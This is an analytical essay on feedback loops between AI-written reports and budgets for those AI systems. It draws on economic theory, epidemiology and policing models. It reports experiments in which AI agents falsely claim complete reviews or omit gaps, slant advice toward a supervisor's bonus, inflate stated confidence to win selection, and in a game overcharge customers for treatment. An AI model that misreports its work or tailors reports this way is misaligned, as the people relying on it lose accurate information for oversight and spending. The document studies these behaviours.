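# Feedback loops between AI reports and spending on AI, and how to audit them

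## How a report can fund the system that wrote it

A reporting loop is a cycle in which an AI system's reports raise spending on running that system, and the spending then shapes its next reports. Organisations use AI systems to look for network intruders, accounting errors or wasted hours in a schedule, and some of these systems also write the summaries that managers read before setting the next budget. This is often sensible, since whoever or whatever watches a problem every day tends to have the best view of it. But it can also mislead the people who pay, because a system with a bigger budget can look in more places and will usually have more to report, even if nothing outside it has changed.

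Computer security is a good place to look for such loops because AI already influences much of the spending there. AI drove more new cybersecurity spending in 2026 than any other factor, while security budgets overall grew modestly (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). Big companies raised their planned spending on systems that monitor employees' use of AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities, The Information reported in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*.

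### Two rounds of an invented case

Suppose a hospital group owns 10,000 laptops, servers and medical devices, and pays a vendor for an AI system that watches 4,000 of them for signs of intrusion. The system is built on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as summarising (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The vendor has set the model up as an agent, meaning that it uses tools and works through complex tasks with little or no human oversight. The model's developer refined it by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The vendor bills by the token, the model's basic unit of text, which is typically a word or part of one (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

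In the first quarter, the system flags 200 suspicious events, and the hospital's analysts confirm that 20 needed action. The quarterly report gives these figures and recommends covering another 4,000 devices. The head of security had expected four or five real incidents. She concludes that the group faces a worse threat than she thought and persuades the board to add $300,000 a year. Some of the money pays for an analyst, but most goes toward the vendor's larger bill.

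In the second quarter the system watches 8,000 devices and flags 380 events, of which the analysts confirm 34. The first page of the new report has a chart showing confirmed events up 70 percent, and the last page recommends covering the remaining 2,000 devices and keeping activity logs for longer. Confirmed events per thousand watched devices fell from 5 to 4.25, so the rise in the chart comes from wider coverage, though to the board it looks like a rising threat. Every number in the report is correct, and the hospital may well need the wider coverage, because some of those 34 events happened on devices that nobody had watched before.

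Each round has the same four steps. First, the system writes a report that includes a reported need, which is the amount of further work or resources the system says the situation requires. Second, the report shapes the belief of the principal, the person or organisation that relies on the reports and decides on the spending (here the head of security and her board). Third, the principal allocates money, staff or computing power. Fourth, the allocation pays for an operation, which produces the material for the next report. The danger is that reported need drifts away from true need, the amount that would be worth paying for if the principal knew all the facts, while each step looks reasonable to the people who carry it out.

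### What separates a loop from ordinary advice

Bengio and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a process whose outputs return to it as inputs. That takes in a great deal. A reporting loop in the narrower sense needs four conditions:

1. The report changes the allocation. With a different report, the principal would have spent a different amount.
2. Part of the money pays for the operation of the system that wrote the report.
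3. That operation changes what goes into the next report.
4. The principal uses the next report to decide on spending again.

Ordinary advice usually meets only the first condition. Suppose a hospital buys a single forecast of winter admissions and hires twelve nurses because of it. The forecast changed the hospital's spending, and it may have been wrong or slanted, but the nurses' wages do not fund the forecasting model and there is no next report. Buying a forecast every year would not create a loop either, if the hospital's decisions had no effect on the new data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) treats that case as an open-loop system with memory, in which the data accumulate but the decision does not influence them.

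Some forecasts change what they forecast. Algorithms that predict house prices can shift those prices, and the altered prices then enter later predictions. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) discuss this effect, usually called performative prediction, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. This feedback loop becomes a reporting loop only if the forecasts also bring the forecasting system more resources. The hospital's loop is closer to what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change how much of the next round's data comes from each part of a population. At the hospital, the board's decision changed which devices the system could get data from.

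A thermostat is a harder case. It turns on the furnace many times a day, the furnace burns fuel that somebody pays for, and the warmer room changes the next reading. But the money goes on fuel, and the thermostat uses the same small amount of electricity whether the house is cold or warm, so the second condition fails. The heat also causes the thermostat to turn the furnace off, and anyone who doubts the reading can check it with another thermometer. If the oil company installed the thermostat, chose the draughtiest spot in the hall for it and charged by the litre, the household would have something close to a reporting loop, even though the device would work exactly as before.

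Meeting the four conditions does not show that anything has gone wrong. If the hospital's staff fix the weaknesses that the system finds, later reports could well shrink. The loop can also work in reverse, when a cut in coverage produces fewer findings, which then seem to justify the cut.

At present, humans nearly always handle the money. Su (2026) points out in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that in current personal-agent products the user sets the permissions and buys the service tier, and the agent earns or loses nothing by its performance. More direct arrangements have been proposed. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for AI agents that share a limited budget, includes an option in which agents request budgets and a coordinator caps the requests "to prevent over-claiming".

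### Why report after report recommends more

There are three main explanations for a series of reports that all recommend more spending on AI: the need is real, closer investigation finds more needs, or something has shaped the reports to please their readers or win resources. All three can be true at once.

When reports keep recommending more spending, the first explanation to consider is a real need, because a reader looking for feedback loops can miss an emergency. If a threat grows faster than the defence, an accurate report will recommend more spending every quarter. The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* linked a burst of corporate security spending to software bugs that AI had found, and described a chief executive who told about 30 engineers to drop everything else after a series of incidents within 48 hours. If one company's AI tool can find a bug, an attacker's tool can probably find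 it too. Repeated requests can also come from underestimation. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict the tokens and outside costs that a task still requires, found that their estimates were systematically optimistic. An agent that starts with too low an estimate will have to ask for more.

In many fields, people find more of a problem when they look harder for it, and epidemiologists have studied this effect closely. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, call it surveillance bias, meaning that the recorded frequency of a condition changes because detection changed, while the actual risk did not. For example, Danish doctors tested 16,970 people for Legionnaires' disease, a bacterial pneumonia, in 2014 and 40,881 in 2022. Reported cases rose from 147 to 274, but cases per thousand people tested fell from about 8.7 to 6.7. Robesyn,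 Uldum and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic testing intensity for Legionnaires’ disease*, adjusted the counts for testing and concluded that the disease itself had not substantially increased. That conclusion rests on the flat overall time trend in their model, because the median municipality's adjusted rate was 2.5 per 100,000 inhabitants in 2014 and 5.2 in 2022. They also found that once doctors tested roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people per 100,000 in a year, further testing produced no further rise in cases.

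The extra Danish patients really were ill, and doctors had probably been missing people like them for years. The testing may have been worth the money, but the headline "Legionnaires' disease is spreading" would have been wrong. Prostate cancer screening is a less happy example. Diagnoses in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s after a new blood test came in, and fell after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening, but Tancredi and colleagues note that deaths did not follow the same pattern. Many of the extra findings were presumably harmless. A hospital that doubles its network monitoring could be finding real problems it used to miss or mostly harmless events, and the count of flagged events will look much the same in both cases.

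An alarm can also raise the count that prompted it. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* warns that the rise in reported cases after the emergency declaration may partly reflect wider testing and more alert clinicians. The analysis could not correct for testing because consistent figures were not available. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) argued that the location of the search matters too, because officers discover incidents only in the neighbourhoods where the software has sent them, and those discoveries then update the software.

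The remaining explanation is that something has shaped the report. One possible influence is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they appear to want to hear. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight language models identical evidence about a fictional company's investments and varied two sentences about whom the model reported to. They also varied whether the chief executive was about to miss a $250,000 bonus that depended on short-term income. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, and models reporting to an external auditor raised theirs by 4.3. The 3.8-point gap is suggestive at best (p = 0.065), and only five of the eight models, several of them small or old, responded significantly to the bonus when reporting to the chief executive. A follow-up that kept the reporting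 line fixed gives firmer support. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. These shifts were towards spending less. Sycophancy would lead a system to report that more is needed only when the reader would like to hear it, so a system that reports to a cost-cutting finance director might understate a need.

A report can also change because it determines who gets resources. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, fixed each agent's answer and evidence, then asked the same model to restate its confidence under various payoff rules. When the rule rewarded only selection, stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the model was asked again in neutral terms, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. A penalty for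 inaccuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed. The agents could see the payoff rule, which a hospital's monitoring system normally could not. Su found in 240 runs that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often agents succeeded at their tasks. The two results are compatible, since changing a claim is much easier than changing the work behind it.

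None of the three explanations (a real need, a wider search and loyalty capture) requires the AI to intend anything. Even for loyalty capture, So and Imas use a definition based on the models' outputs and make no claim about intent. Reinforcement learning can favour reports that human raters happened to like. A vendor can get a similar result with a report template that ends with the heading "Recommended expansion", which the model will fill in every quarter.

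The party with something to gain is often human anyway. The hospital's vendor earns more with every device it covers, and the head of security gets a larger team. CFO Brew's *beware the ai spending trojan horse* (2025) described a survey of 1,500 finance, IT and business leaders in which 62 percent admitted to labelling a purchase as an AI initiative to get it through the budget. The survey's sponsor, Emburse, sells expense-management software, so it has its own interest in reports of undisciplined spending. Even so, the survey is a reminder that a team can use an AI system's report to support a request it already wanted to make.

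### Which step each kind of evidence tests

Most studies test only one step. Zhou and colleagues, So and Imas, and *BAGEN* test the report. They measure what a model recommends, claims or estimates, but no budget changes as a result. Robesyn and colleagues test the operation by measuring how search effort changes the count. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) criticized researchers for using data only to validate theoretical models of feedback loops, and called for studies that record the recommendation, the user's reaction and the retraining that follows in every cycle.

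| Kind of evidence | Step it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Experiments on how AI agents describe their own work | Report |
| Experiments with AI investment advice | Report, and the principal's belief where managers take part |
| Evaluations of dashboards that put a value on AI use | Report |
| Budget surveys | Allocation |
| Trials that switch spending off | Allocation and operation: what is lost when the money stops |
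| Disease surveillance records | Operation |
| Case records from security and workplace management | Several steps together, usually without a comparison group |

Evidence about individual steps is not enough to establish a loop. A model may exaggerate to a principal who discounts everything it writes, or an accurate report may reach a board that panics. Past records of a working loop have a different weakness, because they mix the steps together. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) studies forecasts that drive trades and allocations. It proves that passive historical data cannot show how a forecast will perform once people act on it, but that randomised actions can, at least over short horizons and in simple linear settings.

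The closest thing to a test of the whole loop is a simulation. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates residents who follow an algorithm's suggestions about where to go, while the algorithm keeps retraining on their visits. In the control version, the algorithm trains only once and everything else stays the same. The loop's share of the unvisited venues is the difference between the unvisited percentages in the two versions, divided by the percentage with retraining. If 40 percent of venues went unvisited with retraining and 30 percent without, the loop would account for a quarter of the unvisited venues. This method isolates the effect of the loop, which experiments on a single report cannot do. But the simulated recommender gets no extra money for its suggestions, and no board reads a report and approves a budget.

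## What theory predicts about interested advisers and self-generated evidence

### A budget that feeds on its own reports

A simple equation can supply the budget that the venue simulation lacks. It is an invented illustration and describes no real organisation:

next budget = *n* + *k* × current budget

Here *n* is the true need, and *k* is the further need that the system reports for each unit spent on it. Suppose *n* and the first budget are both 100 (in thousands of dollars, say), and the principal pays the full amount requested in the reports.

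| *k* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 190 | 271 | 651 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | never |
| 1.1 | 100 | 210 | 331 | 1,594 | never |

If *k* is below 1, the budget levels off at *n* / (1 − *k*). If *k* is exactly 1, the budget grows by 100 every round without end, and if *k* is above 1, each increase is larger than the last. In the third round, however, a budget that will level off at 1,000 looks much like one that will never level off, so a board could be years into a loop before it could tell from the figures which kind it had.

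A high *k* does not prove waste. Suppose the hospital's system finds new weaknesses every time it covers more devices, and all of them are worth fixing. The head of security would have paid to fix them if she had known about them, so the initial 100 covered only the need visible at the start, and the whole 1,000 may be well spent. Now suppose only half of the further findings are worth their cost. A principal who could identify those would settle at about 182, but one who could not would still end up at 1,000, the same budget as in the first case.

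The same equation describes machine learning models that engineers keep retraining on data the previous version influenced, which Hardt (2026) studies in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. For example, a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch, which makes people watch them more. Each new prediction is a stable signal (such as the video's quality) plus some multiple of the last prediction. Hardt proves that three consecutive rounds are enough to recover the multiple. In the budget model, an auditor would divide the second increase by the first: (271 − 190) / (190 − 100) = 0.9.

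Few organisations could rely on this test because, as Hardt notes, the ratio isolates the feedback only while both *n* and *k* stay constant. If attackers are becoming more active, the true need could go from 100 to 190 to 271 with no feedback, and the auditor would calculate the same 0.9.

A principal who distrusts the reports might pay only a fixed share of each request. Hardt's results imply that a large enough discount will stop any runaway of this kind. With *k* at 1.5, for example, the budget settles at 200 if the principal pays half of every request. But the principal still wouldn't learn what the organisation needs. Two departments with the same true need of 100, and with *k* at 0.5 and 0.9, would end up with about 67 and 91. Both would get less than they need, and the department whose reports generate more additional need would still get more.

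The model does not depend on anyone's motives. It assumes that *k* stays constant, which is doubtful for an AI system with no stake in its budget. Once such a system has covered everything worth covering, it should stop producing new findings, much as extra testing for Legionnaires' disease in Denmark eventually stopped producing extra cases. A vendor with a stake can keep *k* from falling, for instance by lowering the threshold for an alert or adding a new category of risk, so *k* then depends partly on the vendor's commercial decisions.

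### An adviser who wants a little more

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel asked how much an expert can credibly tell a principal when both know that the expert would prefer a higher figure. Economists call this cheap talk, because the expert gives up nothing by sending a message and the principal cannot verify it.

In the standard textbook case, the right amount of extra spending is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (say, between nothing and $1 million). Only the adviser knows this amount. The principal wants to spend exactly that much, the adviser wants her to spend 0.1 more, and each loses the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount they prefer. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas.

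The adviser cannot credibly report a precise number in this setting. If the principal took the number at face value, the adviser would add 0.1. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and so on until the numbers were uninformative. A rough statement can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The principal spends 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like her to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, and so is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 the adviser does better with "low", and above it with "high", so neither side has a reason to change.

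With two messages, the cut falls at 0.5 − 2*b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. The cut reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At or above that level, the adviser can convey nothing, so the principal ignores the messages and spends 0.5. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions, with up to four messages at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so "a lot is needed" is always a vaguer message than "little is needed".

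A principal who knows the adviser's bias still spends the right amount on average, but with less precision than if the adviser were honest. On the $1 million scale, her typical (root-mean-square) error is about $176,000, against $289,000 with no adviser and zero with an honest one. The adviser dislikes the imprecision too, and would be better off if he could make a binding promise of honesty. The principal overspends systematically only if something else goes wrong, such as her not knowing that the adviser is biased.

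A hospital often cannot tell whether its adviser is biased. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the principal is unsure of the adviser's bias. An adviser who shares her aims can then report low values exactly, but not high ones, because someone who wanted a bigger budget would hardly claim that little was needed, while anyone could claim that a lot was. The board therefore has most reason to doubt a disinterested monitoring system in a real emergency.

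Language models do not seem to behave as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the adviser's role, including the true value, the bias and the payoffs. The models mostly reported the true value plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports fell within 0.002 of that sum, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. A principal who knew the bias could subtract it, but one who treated the report as the true value would overspend by the full amount of the bias. The reader in this test was a statistical procedure that had already learned to subtract the bias, so the models had nothing to gain from being vague, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do when vagueness would benefit them.

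*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an algorithmic adviser that learns by reinforcement, from its own payoffs, which messages to send. If the adviser has an upward bias, the meanings of its messages never settle. In the paper's simulations, it uses a single message for all high values, and for lower values it keeps moving to the message that used to mean the next value up. The adviser and the principal both still do better than in the best outcome of Crawford and Sobel's model, because the principal always knows what each message currently means. A board that reads four reports a year would probably still be interpreting them by last year's meanings.

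The theory derives the bias *b* from what the adviser stands to gain, so it gives no reason to expect bias from an AI system with no stake in its budget. However, experiments on loyalty by So and Imas suggest that the reader's interests can produce a slant instead. In that case *b* could be negative, and could change whenever the report went to a different manager. If the vendor profits from expansion, *b* is positive again, but the bias comes from the people who write the system's instructions and report template. The hospital can check some of the vendor's claims, and once random audits carry a penalty for false ones, those claims are no longer cheap talk.

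### When the expert also sells the treatment

Crawford and Sobel's adviser only gives advice, whereas a vendor that recommends covering more devices also sells the coverage, much as a garage or a dental practice sells the work it recommends. Economists, following Darby and Karni, call such a product a credence good. The customer cannot tell what quality she needs, and often cannot tell afterwards what quality she received. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* lists three ways a seller can exploit this: overtreatment (supplying more than she needs), undertreatment (supplying too little to solve the problem) and overcharging (billing for more than the seller supplied). A security vendor could do any of these, by covering devices that face no real threat, missing an intrusion because a thorough search costs too much, or charging for analysis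 it never ran.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when a purely self-interested expert would be honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives a numerical example. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both small and big ones. If the expert charges 3 and 7, the profit is 1 either way, so the expert has no reason to lie about which treatment the customer needs. At prices of 3 and 9, the big treatment earns three times as much profit, so the expert will recommend it to everyone.

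This only works if customers can see which treatment they received. Otherwise the expert profits most by supplying the small treatment and charging for the big one. Making the expert liable for solving the problem prevents undertreatment, but the expert can still overcharge.

The hospital's contract is far from equal profits, since the vendor gains nothing by advising the hospital to leave things as they are. A flat fee would remove the reward for recommending expansion, but the vendor would then make the most money by doing as little work as possible.

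*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) reports how human experts behaved under such incentives. A test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28 percent of them recommended treatment. According to The Journalist's Resource, the patient was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity. For a cavity like that, Swiss dental guidelines advise regular brushing and another check after a year, not a filling.

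Most of the dentists gave up an easy sale, so they were more honest than a model of pure self-interest would predict. Some of those who recommended treatment may have sincerely disagreed with the guidelines. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment, as one would expect if they were trying to fill empty appointments. This evidence is not conclusive, because less capable dentists might have both fewer patients and worse judgement. A vendor that has already paid for more computing power than its customers use is in much the same position as a dentist with unfilled appointments.

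Competition may not reduce overtreatment much. In the Swiss experiment, the number of dentists nearby had no significant effect on it. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* reports mixed evidence from elsewhere. A study in Taiwan found that more doctors in a specialty meant less unnecessary demand, while one in Japan found that hospitals ran more MRI scans as more of their neighbours bought scanners, to recover the cost of the equipment.

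Erlei and Meub also had the language model GPT-5.1 play the expert. In one-off markets with neither liability nor visible treatments, it always intended to supply the small treatment at the high price, even when the prompt gave it no objective. Telling it to care about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, removed nearly all of the fraud. The instructions gave the model a stake of sorts by assigning it payoffs and telling it to find a strategy for the game, so its default behaviour may not show how a model without a stake would act. Copies of GPT-5.1 also played the customers. Over 16 rounds they learned to buy once prices were low enough, but they ignored the profit margins that would have shown them what the expert was likely to do, so a hospital should probably not count on an AI purchasing assistant to notice this problem.

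The theory assumes that whoever makes the diagnosis keeps the profit. An AI system with no stake keeps nothing, so unequal margins give it no reason of its own to recommend the more expensive option. But when the vendor keeps the profit, the vendor also chooses the system's objective. In the experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and, in some versions, choose its objective. The joint payoff and the expert's own payoff were by far the most popular choices. When customers could see the choice, they favoured experts who had picked the joint payoff, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the choice was hidden. This supports asking the vendor to disclose the system's instructions, provided the hospital can confirm that the system it pays for uses them.

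### Searching where the last search succeeded

Feedback can distort evidence even when nobody has an interest in the result. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classifies feedback loops in machine learning in order to explain how they amplify biases over time. For spending decisions, it is useful to sort the loops by what the decision changes:

- which cases anyone examines, as when police patrol one neighbourhood and not another;
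- what happens in those cases, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely;
- how people present themselves, as when loan applicants adjust their details to suit a scoring system;
- what the next version of the model learns from, as when a language model trains on text that an earlier one wrote.

The policing case has the clearest mathematics. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer covering two areas, A and B, and represent the crime records as an urn of coloured balls.

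1. The urn starts with some red balls for past incidents in area A and some black balls for area B.
2. Each morning the software draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer comes across a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.
4. The next morning's draw uses the updated urn.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The urn does not approach an even split but settles on a random proportion that depends on the balls it started with. If it started with one of each colour, every proportion is equally likely. The software never learns that the areas have the same amount of crime, because it gets little information about the area that is rarely visited.

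Now suppose that a visit to area A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to area B 11 percent of the time. The urn then ends up, with probability 1, sending the officer only to area B, because each discovery there makes the next visit there more likely.

This theorem describes the very long run, and the process is very slow when the rates are this close. If luck played no part, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would need tens of billions of recorded incidents before nine visits in ten went to area B. In any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the real difference in rates. The process is faster when old records fade and the rates are further apart. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let each ball disappear with a small probability every round. Allocating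 patrols in proportion to those rates would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the busier area. In the simulation, that area's share moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 days.

Evidence from outside the loop can greatly reduce the distortion, although, as Ensign and colleagues stress, it does not remove it. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, and the model can combine their reports with the officer's discoveries. If both kinds of record have equal weight, then under their formula for the 10 and 11 percent case the officer goes to area B on 53.6 percent of days, close to the 52.4 percent that would match the crime rates. This result assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and skewed by area.

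They correct for the officer's own discoveries by discarding some of them. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in area A and the rest in area B, the software discards 90 percent of the incidents found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. With equal crime rates, the officer finds nine incidents in A for every one in B. Discarding leaves an average of 0.9 incidents from each area, so the records reflect the equal crime rates. Giving each incident less weight the more often the officer visits its area has the same effect. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, filtering the input brought its predictions close to the correct ratio, although they remained noisy.

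Dividing the hospital's confirmed events by the number of watched devices is a correction of the same kind. Like the policing version, it can't recover information about a place where nobody looks. However, the urn model always has one officer, so its loop sends the officer to the wrong place but doesn't increase the number of officers. A reporting loop can both misdirect spending and increase it.

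The urn model's result does not depend on the adviser having a stake. The model assumes that past findings alone decide where to search next. This may not hold for a disinterested AI system, because its operators can tell it to sample some devices at random and it has no reason to resist. The model also assumes that searchers discover problems at the true rate wherever they look. A vendor with a stake can undermine this assumption by searching first where alerts come easily, or by counting trivial events as findings. The hospital could then get an inflated figure even if it corrected perfectly for the number of devices watched.

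### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that also change the outcome, as house-price forecasts can. It calls a model performatively stable if it is the best available predictor of the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model on that data would produce the same model.

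Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast is 50 percent. Each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75 percent is then stable, because it raises the true chance to 75 percent. In general, if the chance of heads is *μ* above one half when the forecast is 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by *ε* points, the stable forecast is *μ* / (1 − *ε*) above one half. This is the budget formula with *ε* in place of *k*.

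An auditor who compared the 75 percent forecast with the results would find it perfectly accurate, even though the forecast partly caused those results. So a record of accurate forecasts does not rule out a feedback loop. For example, if an AI system predicts 34 confirmed events next quarter and the hospital then pays for enough monitoring to find 34, the prediction will look accurate.

Rewarding accuracy can even make matters worse. Once a forecast's influence counts, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is higher than the stable one. It lies *μ* / (1 − 2*ε*) above one half, which in this example means announcing 83 percent and pushing the true chance up to about 77 percent. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin's outcome predictable enough that the average error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast.

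Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the predictions influence the data weakly enough and the rule for scoring errors is well behaved. Without those conditions it may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. Security teams may see a similar pattern. A warning leads to repairs and nothing happens, so the next report is less alarming, the team turns to other work, and an attacker gets in. Here *k* would be negative, because spending reduces the next reported need. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

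A language model that learns from its own earlier reports is a special case. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes a proof that generative models trained on their own output converge as long as that output makes up a small enough share of the new data. A system that converges can still be wrong, and could settle into recommending more coverage every quarter.

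The framework assumes that somebody trains the model to reduce its prediction errors, and that using the same model twice produces the same data. Either assumption may fail for an AI system with no stake. Its developer may never have trained it to forecast a hospital's needs, and may never retrain it on what happened there. Last year's spending also added staff and software, so an identical report can have a different effect this year. A vendor with a stake may well retrain the system, but to increase contract renewals. The stable point would then be whatever report customers keep paying for, whether or not it is accurate.

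## Experiments on how AI agents report their own work

Theory does not settle which way an AI system's reports will be biased if the system has no stake in its budget. Experimenters can measure the bias by comparing an agent's account of its work with a log of what it did. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents tend to overstate the work they have finished and underestimate the work that remains. Both errors make a project look closer to completion than it is, so they mislead a principal in a different way than an adviser who asks for too much does.

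### Claims of a complete review

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents folders of files to review and checked whether the agents had read the files they claimed to have read. They define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The definition does not depend on motive or on the quality of the work, so an agent that admits to skipping half the files has not overclaimed, however poor its review.

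Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of the settings of a cloud computing system (100 files);
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files);
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a work plan for a software team, based on its backlog of tasks (519 files).

Each folder contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. Every folder fit within the context window of each of the eight commercial models, so none of them had to skip files for lack of space.

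The commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of the twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line from it that appeared in no other file, even if the line only turned up in a search result. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

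Smyth and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge how each of those 774 reports described its coverage. The judge saw the agent's final message and report, and a list of the files the agent had and had not read. It classified 409 reports as falsely claiming a complete review, 213 as not mentioning the gap and 152 as disclosing it. Counting the false claims and omissions together, 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

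The judge assessed each of the 774 reports eight times and gave 91.1 percent of them the same verdict every time. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only left out the gap, and both count as misleading. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but some cases need little judgment. In one run, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

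Omissions are harder to spot than false claims. In one report, GPT-5.6-terra correctly stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had read something from only 136 of them. An agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, so the statement would mislead readers about how much the agent had read. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it left a gap unmentioned in 54. An auditor who looked only for false claims would have ranked it as the most honest.

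The planted defects show how much the unread files mattered:

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and falsely claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, with the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. The extra misses came from unread lines rather than from the claim itself, since agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they had not. The agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects, but their admissions let a manager send someone else to read the rest, which a manager who believes the review is complete has no reason to do.

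An agent may read a defect and still not report it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, and in some of its reports the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The model may have been recalling the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file.

Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9 percent figure does not estimate how often agents skip files in everyday work. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. Skipping files can be sensible, since writing a one-page plan does not require reading 519 documents in full. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading is more worrying, because an agent could have avoided misleading the reader by adding one sentence. For everyday work, they cite an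 analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer. That percentage is a share of those episodes, so it does not give the rate per session.

### When the coverage figure is wrong

If an AI system overstates how much it examined, that would undermine the simplest correction for surveillance bias. In the invented hospital case, dividing by the number of watched devices gave a rate of confirmed events that fell from 5 per thousand to 4.25. Suppose the system had examined only 6,000 of the 8,000 devices. The true rate would then be about 5.7 per thousand, so the corrected figure would fall even though the true rate had risen. If an improved version examined all 8,000 the next quarter, it would find about 45 events at the same rate of attack. The board would see a surge, because reported coverage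 would not have changed.

To isolate the effect of a more thorough search, Smyth and colleagues ran a second experiment with OverclaimBench, consisting of another 1,200 reviews with six of the models. In half of the runs, the agent had to pass parts of the work to subagents (additional agents that it starts and directs), and in the other half it had to work alone. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent, and the share of planted defects that reached the final report from 49.9 to 69.6 percent.

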